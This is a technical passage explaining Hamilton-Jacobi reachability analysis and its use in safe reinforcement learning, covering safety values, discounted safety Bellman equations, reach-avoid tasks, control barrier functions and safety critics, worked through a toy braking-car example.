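The designer first describes the failure set with a *margin function* $g(s)$, which is positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the car, the designer could use $g(d,v) = d - \tfrac12$. The margin is then 0.5 when the car is one cell from the wall and −0.5 when it is at the wall.

A run avoids failure if its margin never becomes negative, which depends only on the smallest margin along the way. The *safety value* of a state is the largest value that the best choice of actions can give to this smallest margin:

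$$V(s) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s^\pi_t).$$

The feasible region consists of the states where $V(s)$ is not negative.

Reachability analysis uses the smallest margin in a run rather than the sum, because in a sum, large margins early on could offset a crash later. The car that starts at (10, 2) and never brakes has margins of 9.5, 6.5, 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5. Their sum is 17.5, which is positive even though the car crashes, while the smallest margin is −2.5.

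From a feasible state, the car keeps the largest margin by braking at once, so

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - \frac12 .$$

At (10, 2) this is 8.5, because a car that brakes immediately stops nine cells from the wall. The policy that achieves the safety value therefore drives poorly. It shows what remains possible, and a different policy can drive fast as long as it stays in states where $V$ is not negative.

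Many margin functions describe the same failure set. The designer could use $100d - 50$ instead of $d - \tfrac12$, which would multiply every safety value by 100 without changing its sign.

### A recursion with a minimum in place of a sum

Like a return in the Bellman equation, the smallest margin of a run splits into two parts, the margin now and the smallest margin from the next step onwards:

$$\min_{t\ge 0} g(s_t) = \min\Big\{ g(s_0),\; \min_{t \ge 1} g(s_t) \Big\}.$$

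The agent's action cannot change $g(s_0)$, so the best it can do is to make the second part as large as possible. With $s'$ for the state that action $a$ leads to, this gives

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

An algorithm can solve this equation by starting with $V = g$ and repeatedly recalculating the right-hand side for every state. In the next table, a crashed car stays where it hit the wall.

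| State | Start | After one sweep | After two sweeps | After three sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 3) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (6, 2) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

State (3, 3) looks safe at first, with a margin of 2.5. Its best next state is (1, 2), whose margin is 0.5, so the first sweep lowers the value of (3, 3) to 0.5. The same sweep lowers the value of (1, 2) to −0.5, because every action there hits the wall. The second sweep then lowers (3, 3) to −0.5 as well. Each sweep thus carries the effect of a collision one step further back from the wall.

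After $k$ sweeps, a state has a negative value exactly when the car cannot avoid a crash within $k$ steps. The car can delay an unavoidable crash by at most two steps, so two sweeps label every state correctly. A system with longer delays needs more sweeps. For the unstable point that doubles its distance at every step, no finite number of sweeps finds all the irrecoverable states. If the computation stops early, the values are too high, and some irrecoverable states still look safe.

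An agent can also use $V$ to identify unsafe actions. Accelerating at (6, 2) takes the car from a state with value 4.5 to one with value −0.5, so the agent can reject that action without needing a penalty.

### The same equation in continuous time

Control engineers usually describe a machine by a differential equation, $\dot s = f(s,a)$. Let $V(s,t)$ be the best smallest margin between time $t$ and a final time $T$. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the recursion becomes

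$$V(s,t) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a V\big(s + f(s,a)\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t\big)\Big\}.$$

For a smooth $V$, the second entry is approximately $V(s,t)$ plus $\Delta t$ times its rate of change along the motion. Subtracting $V(s,t)$ from both sides and letting $\Delta t$ shrink gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality*, from which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes its name:

$$0 = \min\Big\{ g(s) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \nabla V \cdot f(s,a) \Big\}, \qquad V(s,T) = g(s).$$

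Neither entry is ever negative, and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the margin will never be smaller than it is now. If the second is zero, the margin may still reach its lowest point later, and $V$ stays constant as long as the agent acts optimally.

In a continuous version of the car example, the car's distance $d$ shrinks at rate $v$, the driver can change $v$ at any rate $a$ between −1 and 1, and the margin $g$ is $d$. Full braking from speed $v$ covers a distance of $v^2/2$, so with plenty of time left the safety value should be $V = d - v^2/2$. While the car is moving, $V$ changes at the rate $-v - va$, which has a maximum of zero at $a = -1$. The other entry, $g - V$, is $v^2/2$, which is never negative. The smaller of the two is therefore zero, as the equation requires.

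In many problems $V$ has kinks, for example where the best action switches from steering left to steering right. It has no gradient there, so the equation does not apply in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians instead use *viscosity solutions*, for which they check the equation at a kink using smooth functions that touch $V$ from above or below.

### Playing against the worst disturbance

A model never matches a machine exactly. Reachability analysis can allow for wind, slippery roads or modelling errors by adding a disturbance $w$ to the dynamics and assuming the worst values within set bounds. The problem becomes a game in which the controller tries to keep the smallest margin high and the disturbance tries to lower it. In discrete time, the recursion is

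$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a \min_w V(s')\Big\}.$$

The continuous equation changes in the same way, and its second entry becomes $\max_a \min_w \nabla V\cdot f(s,a,w)$. The result is called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality, after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of differential games.

Suppose a disturbance can change the continuous car's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. In the worst case, full braking slows the car at a rate of only 0.8, and the safety value becomes $d - v^2/1.6$. At speed 3, the car needs a distance of 5.625 to stop instead of 4.5.

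The order in which the controller and the disturbance act can matter. Suppose a driver has to pick one of two lanes and a rock falls into one of them. If the rock falls after the driver has chosen, the worst case is always a crash, but a driver who sees it fall first can always avoid it. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives the disturbance the advantage. The disturbance uses a *non-anticipative* strategy, which means it may respond to everything the controller has done up to the present moment, but not to future actions. This makes the result cautious, because a controller that succeeds against such a disturbance also succeeds against any disturbance that does not react to it.

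The guarantee covers only disturbances within the bounds, and wide bounds shrink the feasible region. On the icy road, where the worst case is brakes that never work, the feasible region contains only states in which the car is parked. As Ganai and colleagues describe, Akametalu and colleagues instead estimated the bounds in 2014 from observations of the system, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction.

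Replacing the worst case with an average also causes a problem, because the sign of $V$ no longer shows whether the car is safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted form of the recursion that averages $V$ over random next states. On the icy road, averaging without a discount gives (1, 1) a value of 0.4 and (2, 2) a value of 0.31. The car crashes from (2, 2) with probability 0.19, but the value there is still positive because the average includes the successful stops as well as the crashes.

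Ganai and colleagues make the same objection to averaging and describe a remedy. Replace the margin with an indicator $I(s)$ that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and solve

$$\phi(s) = \max\Big\{ I(s),\; \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s')\big] \Big\}.$$

The solution $\phi(s)$ is the smallest achievable probability of ever failing, which is 0.19 at (2, 2). It loses the information about how close the car comes to the wall.

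### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The usual way to solve these equations is to divide the state space into a grid and store one value at each point. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two dimensions need 10,000 values. Six dimensions need $10^{12}$ values, which take about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and 18 dimensions need $10^{36}$. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid approach on systems with at most six dimensions.

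Engineers can sometimes split a system into parts that they can solve separately, or exploit a special structure such as convexity. They can also analyse a simpler model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a safety analysis that treated a quadrotor drone as a point mass. The real drone learned a controller by trial and error without crashing, and it retreated safely when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance during flight. The guarantee holds with such a simple model only if the effects of everything it leaves out stay within the disturbance bounds.

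### What a learning algorithm needs from the recursion

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by using a neural network to approximate $V$, even for a system with many dimensions. The network learns from the transitions the agent experiences, without a model of the dynamics. But its estimates start out arbitrary, and repeated updates have to bring them to the correct values.

The ordinary Bellman equation has this property because it is a *contraction*. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ after one sweep. Repeated sweeps therefore bring all starting estimates to the same solution.

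The safety recursion is not a contraction. A car parked five cells from the wall can stay there, so if staying is its best option the recursion reads

$$V(5,0) = \min\{4.5,\; V(5,0)\},$$

which is true for any number up to 4.5. An estimate of −100 for every state satisfies the recursion everywhere, although it labels the whole road as lost. Starting with $V = g$ avoids such false solutions on a grid. A learning algorithm, whose errors can push an estimate too low at any time, has no such protection.

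Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repair this with a discount factor. Their *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

If the values of the next states change by at most $\varepsilon$, the maximum changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the minimum. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces this to $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the equation is a contraction and has exactly one solution. For the parked car with $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution is 4.5. From a starting estimate of −100, the first sweep gives −89.55, and each sweep shrinks the error by a tenth.

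The repair also works against a worst-case disturbance, because taking a minimum over $w$ does not increase the difference between value functions either. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves the contraction for a game between the controller and the disturbance, and uses it for emergency collision avoidance in cars.

### What the discount costs

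*$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. From (3, 3), the car's best run has margins of 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the run ends at once with probability 0.1, after one step with probability 0.09, and otherwise the car crashes. The discounted value is therefore

$$0.1 \times 2.5 + 0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times (-0.5) = -0.11,$$

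and the car correctly counts as lost. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the same calculation gives

$$0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 + 0.64 \times (-0.5) = 0.26,$$

which wrongly labels (3, 3) as safe. The sign changes at a discount factor of about 0.87.

A run that ends early counts as safe if it has not failed yet, so discounting can raise a state's value above its true safety value but never lower it below that. The discounted equation can therefore label irrecoverable states as safe, but it never labels safe states as irrecoverable.

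Long delays make the error worse. Suppose a doomed system keeps a margin of 2.5 for 100 steps and then fails with a margin of −0.5. Its discounted value is negative only if $\gamma^{100}$ is greater than 2.5/3, so $\gamma$ must be above 0.998. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one, but learning slows down. The parked car's estimate takes 66 sweeps to get from −100 to within 0.1 of the right value when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 692 when it is 0.99.

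With discounting, the size of the margin now affects the signs of the values, which it did not before. If a crashed car had a margin of −10 instead of −0.5, (3, 3) would have a negative value even with $\gamma = 0.8$. A more negative margin inside the failure set therefore has some of the same effect as a larger penalty.

Ganai and colleagues also describe an alternative by Akametalu and colleagues (2018), who discount the violation itself. With the sign used here, the recursion is

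$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $g$ is zero outside the failure set and negative inside. The value of (3, 3) is then $-0.5\gamma^2$, which is negative for every positive discount factor. In exact arithmetic this version never mislabels a state. But all feasible states have the value zero, so the values do not show how close a safe car is to danger, and a crash many steps away produces a number that is hard to tell from zero.

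Researchers still disagree about the right form of the discounted recursion. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different recursion, intended to be a contraction and still give the correct set of states.

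### Learning safety values in simulation

To learn from experience, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, it moves this estimate a little towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The agent can calculate this target from the transition and the margin alone. The method differs from ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm for estimating action values, only in its target, so existing software needs few changes.

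Fisac and colleagues first applied this method to systems small enough to solve by other means, and compared the results of Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions. The comparisons support the method in low dimensions. The researchers then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions, including a lunar lander and a jumping half-cheetah, for which they combined the learned safety value with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. At 18 dimensions there is no grid solution to check the learned region against, so these experiments show that the method can run and produce useful policies, but they are weaker evidence that the region is correct.

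### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

A robot can usually stay safe by doing nothing. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore extend the method to *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system has to reach a target without entering the failure set first. A second margin function, $\ell(s)$, is positive inside the target and negative outside it. The score of a run is

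$$\max_{t\ge 0}\, \min\Big\{ \ell(s_t),\; \min_{k \le t} g(s_k) \Big\}.$$

It is positive if at some step $t$ the system is in the target and has not failed up to then. The best achievable score satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum shows whether the system is already in the target or can still reach it. The outer minimum overrides this result if the system has failed.

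The system only has to avoid failure until it reaches the target. If the target is every state within two cells of the wall, a car at (3, 3) succeeds by braking to (1, 2), even though it then crashes. A designer who wants the car to survive has to include that in the target, for example by requiring the car to be at rest. In other cases, avoiding failure until the target is reached is all the designer wants. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not enter a junction until it has reached a point where other traffic can see it.

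From a given state, a system may be able to reach the target and able to avoid failure, but unable to do both because they require different actions. Computing the states for each goal separately and taking their overlap can therefore include states from which the system can't reach the target without failing.

The undiscounted reach-avoid recursion is not a contraction, so Hsu and colleagues add a discount as before:

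$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

This time the error is on the cautious side. A run that ends early counts as a failure unless the system is already in the target, so discounting can lower a value but not raise it. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor, the system can safely reach the target from every state with a non-negative discounted value. They also prove that increasing the discount factor never removes states from the set with non-negative values, and that under mild conditions this set approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

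Suppose the car's target is to be at rest within two cells of the wall, with $\ell(d,v) = \min\{2.5-d,\; 0.5-v\}$. From (4, 3), the car can reach the target in three steps, through (2, 2) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value of (4, 3) is −0.06, so the method fails to recognize that the target is reachable from there. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.95 makes the value 0.21, which corrects the error.

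Hsu and colleagues report that learning with deep networks is extremely slow if it starts with a discount factor as high as 0.99. In several experiments, they therefore started the discount factor at 0.8 and repeatedly halved its distance from 1 during training.

### Results of reach-avoid learning

In the simplest test, a point moving upwards at a constant rate, and able to steer only sideways, had to get past obstacles to a target box. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for failing. With a penalty of 0.1, the ordinary method learned much more slowly than theirs. With a penalty of 1, it came close to theirs but ended with a somewhat lower success rate, and its paths often passed near obstacles.

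In a second layout with two thin obstacles, ordinary learning failed to steer around them from the central region, even when a collision ended the run. The reach-avoid method was correct except near part of the boundary. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the methods also used different discount factors, 0.95 for ordinary learning and 0.9999 for reach-avoid.

On larger systems, the network made errors that the theorem rules out for exact solutions. Hsu and colleagues compared the network's prediction for each test state with a simulated run of the learned policy. In a *false success*, the network predicts that the policy will reach the target safely but the run fails. In a *false failure*, the network predicts failure but the run succeeds.

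| System | State dimensions | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The cars in this table drive at constant speed and can only steer. They must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. An exact solution would have a false-success rate of zero, so these errors come from the networks and their training.

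The last row is a disturbance game between two such cars. The attacker tries to reach a target before the defender catches it, and the network learns both players' actions. Hsu and colleagues checked whether the learned defender was the worst opponent by replacing its actions with each of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, fixed sequences. They ran a second round where these left the outcome undecided. One of the sequences stopped the attacker in 33% of the sampled states from which it had beaten the learned defender. A learned worst case may therefore be much milder than the real one. The check changed the outcome in only 1.2% of the states from which the attacker had lost.

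### One equation for several tasks

Avoiding failure and reaching a goal are two of the five standard tasks in the reachability literature. Hirsch and colleagues list them for problems with a fixed final time $T$.

| Task | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | be in a given set at time $T$ | be at rest at noon |
| Reach | enter a target by time $T$ | get to the charger by noon |
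| Avoid | stay within the constraints until $T$ | not hit the wall before noon |
| Constrained terminal set | stay within the constraints until $T$ and be in a given set then | be at rest at noon without having hit the wall |
| Reach-avoid | enter a target by $T$ and stay within the constraints until then | get to the charger by noon without hitting the wall on the way |

None of the five includes all the others. Hirsch and colleagues therefore define a *generalized reach-avoid task*, in which the system has two ways to succeed. It can reach the target by time $T$, or it can be in the terminal set at time $T$. In either case it must stay within the constraints until it succeeds. With a margin function $b(s)$ for the terminal set, and the other margins as before, the value function solves

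$$0 = \min\Big\{ g - V,\; \max\Big\{ \ell - V,\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,w) \Big\}\Big\},$$

$$V(s,T) = \min\big\{ g(s),\; \max\{\ell(s),\, b(s)\}\big\}.$$

The paper proves that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution, and it allows moving targets and obstacles. Each standard task corresponds to a particular choice of margins. For example, setting $\ell = -\infty$ removes the target, and if $b$ is also at least as large as $g$, the equation reduces to the one for avoiding failure.

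When there is a disturbance, solving the reach-avoid task and the constrained terminal-set task separately, and counting a state as good if either has a positive value, can fail. The paper gives a counterexample in which a point on a line starts at −2. The controller pushes it to the right with a speed between 0 and 1, and the disturbance adds a velocity between −1 and 1. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, the terminal set is everything below 1, and $T$ is 4.

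The disturbance can keep the point out of the target by always pushing left. It can also keep the point out of the terminal set by always pushing right, which takes it at least to 2. Neither task can therefore be guaranteed on its own, and both separate values are negative. But the combined task succeeds whatever either player does, because a point that ends at 1 or beyond must have passed through the target, and a point that ends below 1 is in the terminal set.

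The terminal set also lets a designer join tasks in sequence. Suppose a delivery robot should reach a charger by noon or, if it does not, be able to carry on safely in the afternoon. The designer computes the value function of the afternoon task, then uses it as $b$ in the morning task. Hirsch and colleagues prove that this gives the exact value function of the combined task. The same method works for a system whose dynamics change at a known time, because the value function after the change becomes the terminal condition for the period before it.

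## Do penalties and reachability compute the same thing?

Without a task reward, a penalty and a reachability computation identify the same feasible region. Adding a task reward makes it harder, and sometimes impossible, to determine that region from the penalised values, even when the penalty is large enough to keep the best policy safe. The two methods also lead to different actions once failure is unavoidable.

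### With no task reward

Suppose the car earns nothing for driving and pays a one-off penalty $p$ if it crashes. From a feasible state, the best policy never pays, so the state's value is 0. From an irrecoverable state every policy pays, and the best one pays as late as possible. If $t$ is the longest possible delay, then

$$V_p(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if some policy avoids failure from } s,\\ -p\,\gamma^{t} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

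From (3, 3), the car can delay the crash for two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of 10, the discounted value is therefore −10 × 0.81 = −8.1. The safety value of (3, 3) is also negative, at −0.5.

| State | Longest delay before a crash | Penalised value, $p=10$ | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | no crash | 0 | 8.5 |
| (4, 3) | no crash | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 2 steps | −8.1 | −0.5 |
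| (1, 2) | 1 step | −9 | −0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 step | −9 | −1.5 |

Both values are negative for exactly the irrecoverable states. The size of the penalised value depends only on how long the car can delay the crash, while the size of the safety value depends on how close the car comes to the wall, or how far past it the car ends up.

A run incurs the penalty at most once, so its discounted sum has at most one nonzero term. Any such term is negative, so the sum equals the smallest term. The penalised value is therefore the discounted safety value of Akametalu and colleagues for a very crude margin, which is $-p$ in the failure set and 0 everywhere else.

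Massiani and colleagues computed this case for their simplified satellite. With no task reward, their formula gives a threshold penalty of zero, so any positive penalty works. At a penalty of 1, every cut-off between −0.0054 and 0 separated the feasible states from the rest. A grid computation can resolve a gap this narrow, but a neural network would need errors well below 1% of the penalty to do the same.

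### How a task reward moves the boundary

If the car's reward at each step is its speed, feasible states have different values, and a car that can no longer avoid crashing still collects some reward first. Massiani and colleagues prove that the feasible region can still be a *level set*, meaning that it consists of exactly the states whose value is at least some number $z$. If the time to failure is bounded, a large enough penalty achieves this by giving every state outside the region a lower value than every state inside.

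For the car, separating the two sets by value takes a larger penalty than making every optimal policy safe. The lowest value inside the region is 0, for example at (1, 0), where the car has to stay parked. The highest value outside is at (3, 3), where the car can collect 4.7 in reward before it incurs the penalty $p$, so the state's value is $4.7 - 0.81p$. At a penalty of 5, every optimal policy is safe, because the safety threshold is 3.6. But the value at (3, 3) is then 0.65, which is higher than the value at (1, 0), so no cut-off separates the two sets. A cut-off exists only if the penalty is above 5.8.

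The right cut-off also changes with the reward. The next table uses a penalty of 20 throughout.

| Reward per step | Lowest feasible value | Highest irrecoverable value | Cut-offs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16.2 | above −16.2, up to 0 |
| speed | 0 | −11.5 | above −11.5, up to 0 |
| speed minus 1 | −10 | −13.4 | above −13.4, up to −10 |

A designer who kept a cut-off of 0 for the reward in the last row would classify every state within ten cells of the wall as lost. The same effect occurs in the satellite example. With deductions for high speed and thruster use, and a penalty of 136, only cut-offs between −4.54 and −4.53 worked.

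Massiani and colleagues warn that if the cut-off is too high, the agent may be unable to stay inside the smaller set that results. Suppose the car's reward is its speed and the designer chooses a cut-off of 2. The state (4, 3) has a value of 2.9, so it counts as safe. The only safe action there is to brake, which leads to (2, 2). That state has a value of 1, so it lies outside the set.

A designer who knows the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$ can avoid some of this guesswork. A safe policy earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so this number works as a cut-off once the penalty has pushed the value of every irrecoverable state below it. When the reward is speed minus 1, this gives the correct cut-off of −10 if the penalty is above 15.8. However, the designer cannot tell from the values alone whether the penalty is large enough.

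### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often certify safety with a *control barrier function*, which reduces the question of safety forever to a check of one step. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Your Value Function is a Control Barrier Function*, define it for discrete time as a function $h$ with two properties:

$$h(s) < 0 \ \text{ for every } s \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \max_a h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s) \ \text{ whenever } h(s) \ge 0,$$

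where $\alpha$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Wherever $h$ is not negative, some action keeps it that way. An agent that always takes such actions never enters the failure set, because $h$ is negative there. The constant $\alpha$ limits how quickly the agent may approach the edge.

The safety value has both properties. It is negative in the failure set, and its recursion implies that the best action never lowers it. Other barrier functions may certify only part of the feasible region. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that engineers usually need a model and a low-dimensional system to construct a barrier function, and that the result can be too cautious.

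Even a barrier function that equals the safety value can impose a stricter rule than reachability. Yang and colleagues show this with a car that can brake at up to 10 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. If the car is 10 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s, it needs 5 metres to stop, so its safety value is the remaining 5. The reachability rule requires only that the next value is not negative, so the car may coast. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the barrier rule requires a next value of at least 4.5. Coasting would give 4, so the car has to brake at about half its full force.

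A penalised value can also serve as a barrier function once the designer subtracts the cut-off $z$ from it. Massiani and colleagues prove this for continuous time when the penalty is large enough for a cut-off to exist and the feasible region is closed and bounded. The value function must also have a continuous gradient inside the region, and that gradient must not be zero at the region's edge. Like the threshold theorem, this result does not cover machines whose dynamics are smooth everywhere.

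In discrete time, the task reward can make the result a weak barrier. With a cut-off of 0, the car's value falls from 1 at (2, 2) to 0 at (1, 1), because no reward remains. The condition then holds only for $\alpha = 1$, which puts no limit on how fast the car approaches the edge.

### Learning and checking a barrier function

Tan and colleagues leave out the task reward, so the cut-off is known in advance. The agent earns 1 for every step that ends outside the failure set, and the run ends when it fails. This alive bonus is a penalty in another form. Every feasible state has value $1/(1-\gamma)$, and every irrecoverable state has a lower value. For the car, the value is 10 at (4, 3) and 1 at (3, 3).

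If every irrecoverable state fails within $H$ steps, then subtracting any number above $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ and up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the optimal value function gives a barrier function. A learned value function also works if its error is below

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, this allows an error of about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. (The paper gives 47, which does not follow from its formula.) The tolerance shrinks quickly when failure is slow or the discount factor is low. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 100$, it is about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 10.

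They tested the idea on CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. The system fails if the pole tilts by 12° or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. A neural network learned the values over two million steps, and the cut-off was 50. Three additions improved the result:

- The network's output could not leave the range from 0 to 100.
- The researchers sampled failure states directly and trained the network to give them a value of 0, because a run that ends on failure never explores most of the failure set.
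- Training runs started from a wide variety of states.

The researchers sampled states and measured the learned function's *validity*, the share of states in which both barrier conditions held, and its *coverage*, the share that it classified as safe. They needed both measures because a function that classifies no states as safe can have perfect validity but is useless. The basic network, trained from varied starting states but without the other two additions, had a validity of only 0.48, although its policy earned 493 of a possible 500 points. Limiting the output raised validity to 0.75 but reduced coverage from 0.77 to 0.48. With all three additions, validity was close to 1.

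A good policy rarely goes near the edge, so a high return is poor evidence that the values are correct there. Validity is better evidence, but it is measured only on the sampled states. When the researchers used the best network to correct a policy that acted at random, some runs still failed.

### Where safety critics fit

Tan and colleagues' network is close to a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of how likely or how near failure is after a given action. The usual training signal is binary. Let $c(s)$ be 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. For the safest policy, Yang and colleagues give the recursion

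$$F(s) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\min_a F(s'),$$

in which the factor $1-c(s)$ stops the count at the first failure. Without randomness, $F$ is 0 in a feasible state and $\gamma^t$ in an irrecoverable one. Multiplying it by $-p$ gives the penalised value with no task reward. The critic therefore uses the mathematics of a penalty, but like a safety value it keeps safety separate from the task.

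When outcomes are random, the discounted estimate mixes probability with delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.28 can mean that a crash is certain in 12 steps, or that there is a 31% chance of a crash on the next step and none afterwards. Without the discount, the estimate is the probability of a crash. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) removes the discount for systems without randomness, so the exact values are 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. But as with the undiscounted safety recursion, a function that labels every state unsafe also satisfies the paper's Bellman equation.

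Readers cannot tell from a critic's name alone which signal it uses. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on robot safety, uses "HJ safety critic" for a learned reachability function, which estimates the smallest continuous margin rather than a discounted sum of failures.

The signals differ most before the learner has failed. Until the first crash, the binary signal is always 0, so it is the same for a car that stops nine cells from the wall and one that stops one cell away. The margin function distinguishes the two cars, with smallest margins of 8.5 and 0.5. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability functions are better suited to finding an accurate boundary because they can use such distances.

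A margin does not replace the experience of failure, however. A car that brakes from (4, 3) stops one cell from the wall, and its smallest margin is 0.5. A car that brakes from (3, 3) is also one cell from the wall after one step, with the same smallest margin so far, but it crashes on the next step. Only the crash shows that (3, 3) was irrecoverable. A learner that has never seen a negative margin can predict one only from a model or by extrapolation.

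When a robot sees only camera images, designers may have no physical distance to use as the margin and may have to learn it from examples. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method in which a classifier learns the margin from observations labelled as failures or non-failures. Like a binary critic, the classifier needs failures in its training data, and the size of the margin it learns need not correspond to any distance.

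### Changing the task or the discount factor

The safety value depends on the failure set and the dynamics, but not on the task. If the designer rewards the car for saving fuel instead of for speed, the feasible region stays the same and the safety value remains usable. A penalised value has to be learned again, possibly with a larger penalty and a different cut-off. Worn brakes change the dynamics, so both functions are out of date.

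Unlike the safety value, the penalised value gives the highest return that any safe policy can earn from a state in the feasible region, such as 2.9 at (4, 3). Massiani and colleagues regard this as its main attraction, because standard reinforcement learning can produce a single function that is both optimal for the task and safe. That is reasonable for a machine with one fixed task, but a separate safety value saves more work for a robot that will get new tasks every week.

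The undiscounted safety value is the same whether a crash comes after two steps or two hundred. The penalised value without a task reward shrinks towards zero as the delay grows, although its sign is always correct. Learned safety values usually need a discount too, and the discounted version by Fisac and colleagues can have the wrong sign in a state where failure is unavoidable but many steps away.

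*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) instead discounts each margin, as Akametalu and colleagues do, to find the states from which a system can remain safely inside a target. This keeps the sign correct, but when failure is unavoidable, the value shrinks toward zero the later the failure occurs, as a discounted penalty does. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* reports numerical experiments in which the boundaries from its discounted recursion agreed with standard Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

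### What to do when failure is certain

No policy can satisfy a state constraint from an irrecoverable state, so the constraint alone cannot rank the agent's actions there. Penalty-based values still rank them by how long they delay failure, while safety values rank them by how small they keep the violation.

At (1, 3), the car hits the wall on the next step whatever it does. If its reward is its speed, with a one-off penalty for crashing, the best action is to keep its speed of 3, because that earns more reward and the penalty is the same for every action. Braking, which most engineers would want, has the higher safety value because it takes the car one cell past the wall's position instead of two, for a margin of −1.5 instead of −2.5.

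The designer's margin function determines what counts as a small violation. At (3, 3), the car can hit the wall immediately at speed 3, or brake twice and hit it at speed 1. Either way it ends at $d = 0$ with a margin of −0.5, so both crashes give the same safety value. If the margin of a crashed car were minus its speed, the gentler crash would give a higher safety value. A designer can similarly make the penalty depend on impact speed.

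Delay and severity can also conflict. Suppose a driver who cannot avoid an accident can either scrape a barrier on the next step, with a margin of −1, or hit a lorry ten steps later, with a margin of −2. A fixed penalty of $p$ favours the lorry, since the discounted penalty is $0.35p$ instead of $0.9p$. The undiscounted safety value favours the barrier. Discounting each margin favours the lorry again, at −0.70 against −0.9, so a learned safety value can also favour delay. Waiting has some merit if the model may be wrong or someone may still intervene, but neither method estimates those probabilities.

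*Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that reachability values separate two problems, maximising reward inside the feasible region and recovering outside it. Yang and colleagues train a policy to maximise return inside the estimated region and, outside it, to minimise a safety function the designer chooses. Outside the region, the policy learns to delay failure if that function is based on $\gamma^t$, and to reduce the worst constraint violation if it is based on the worst margin.

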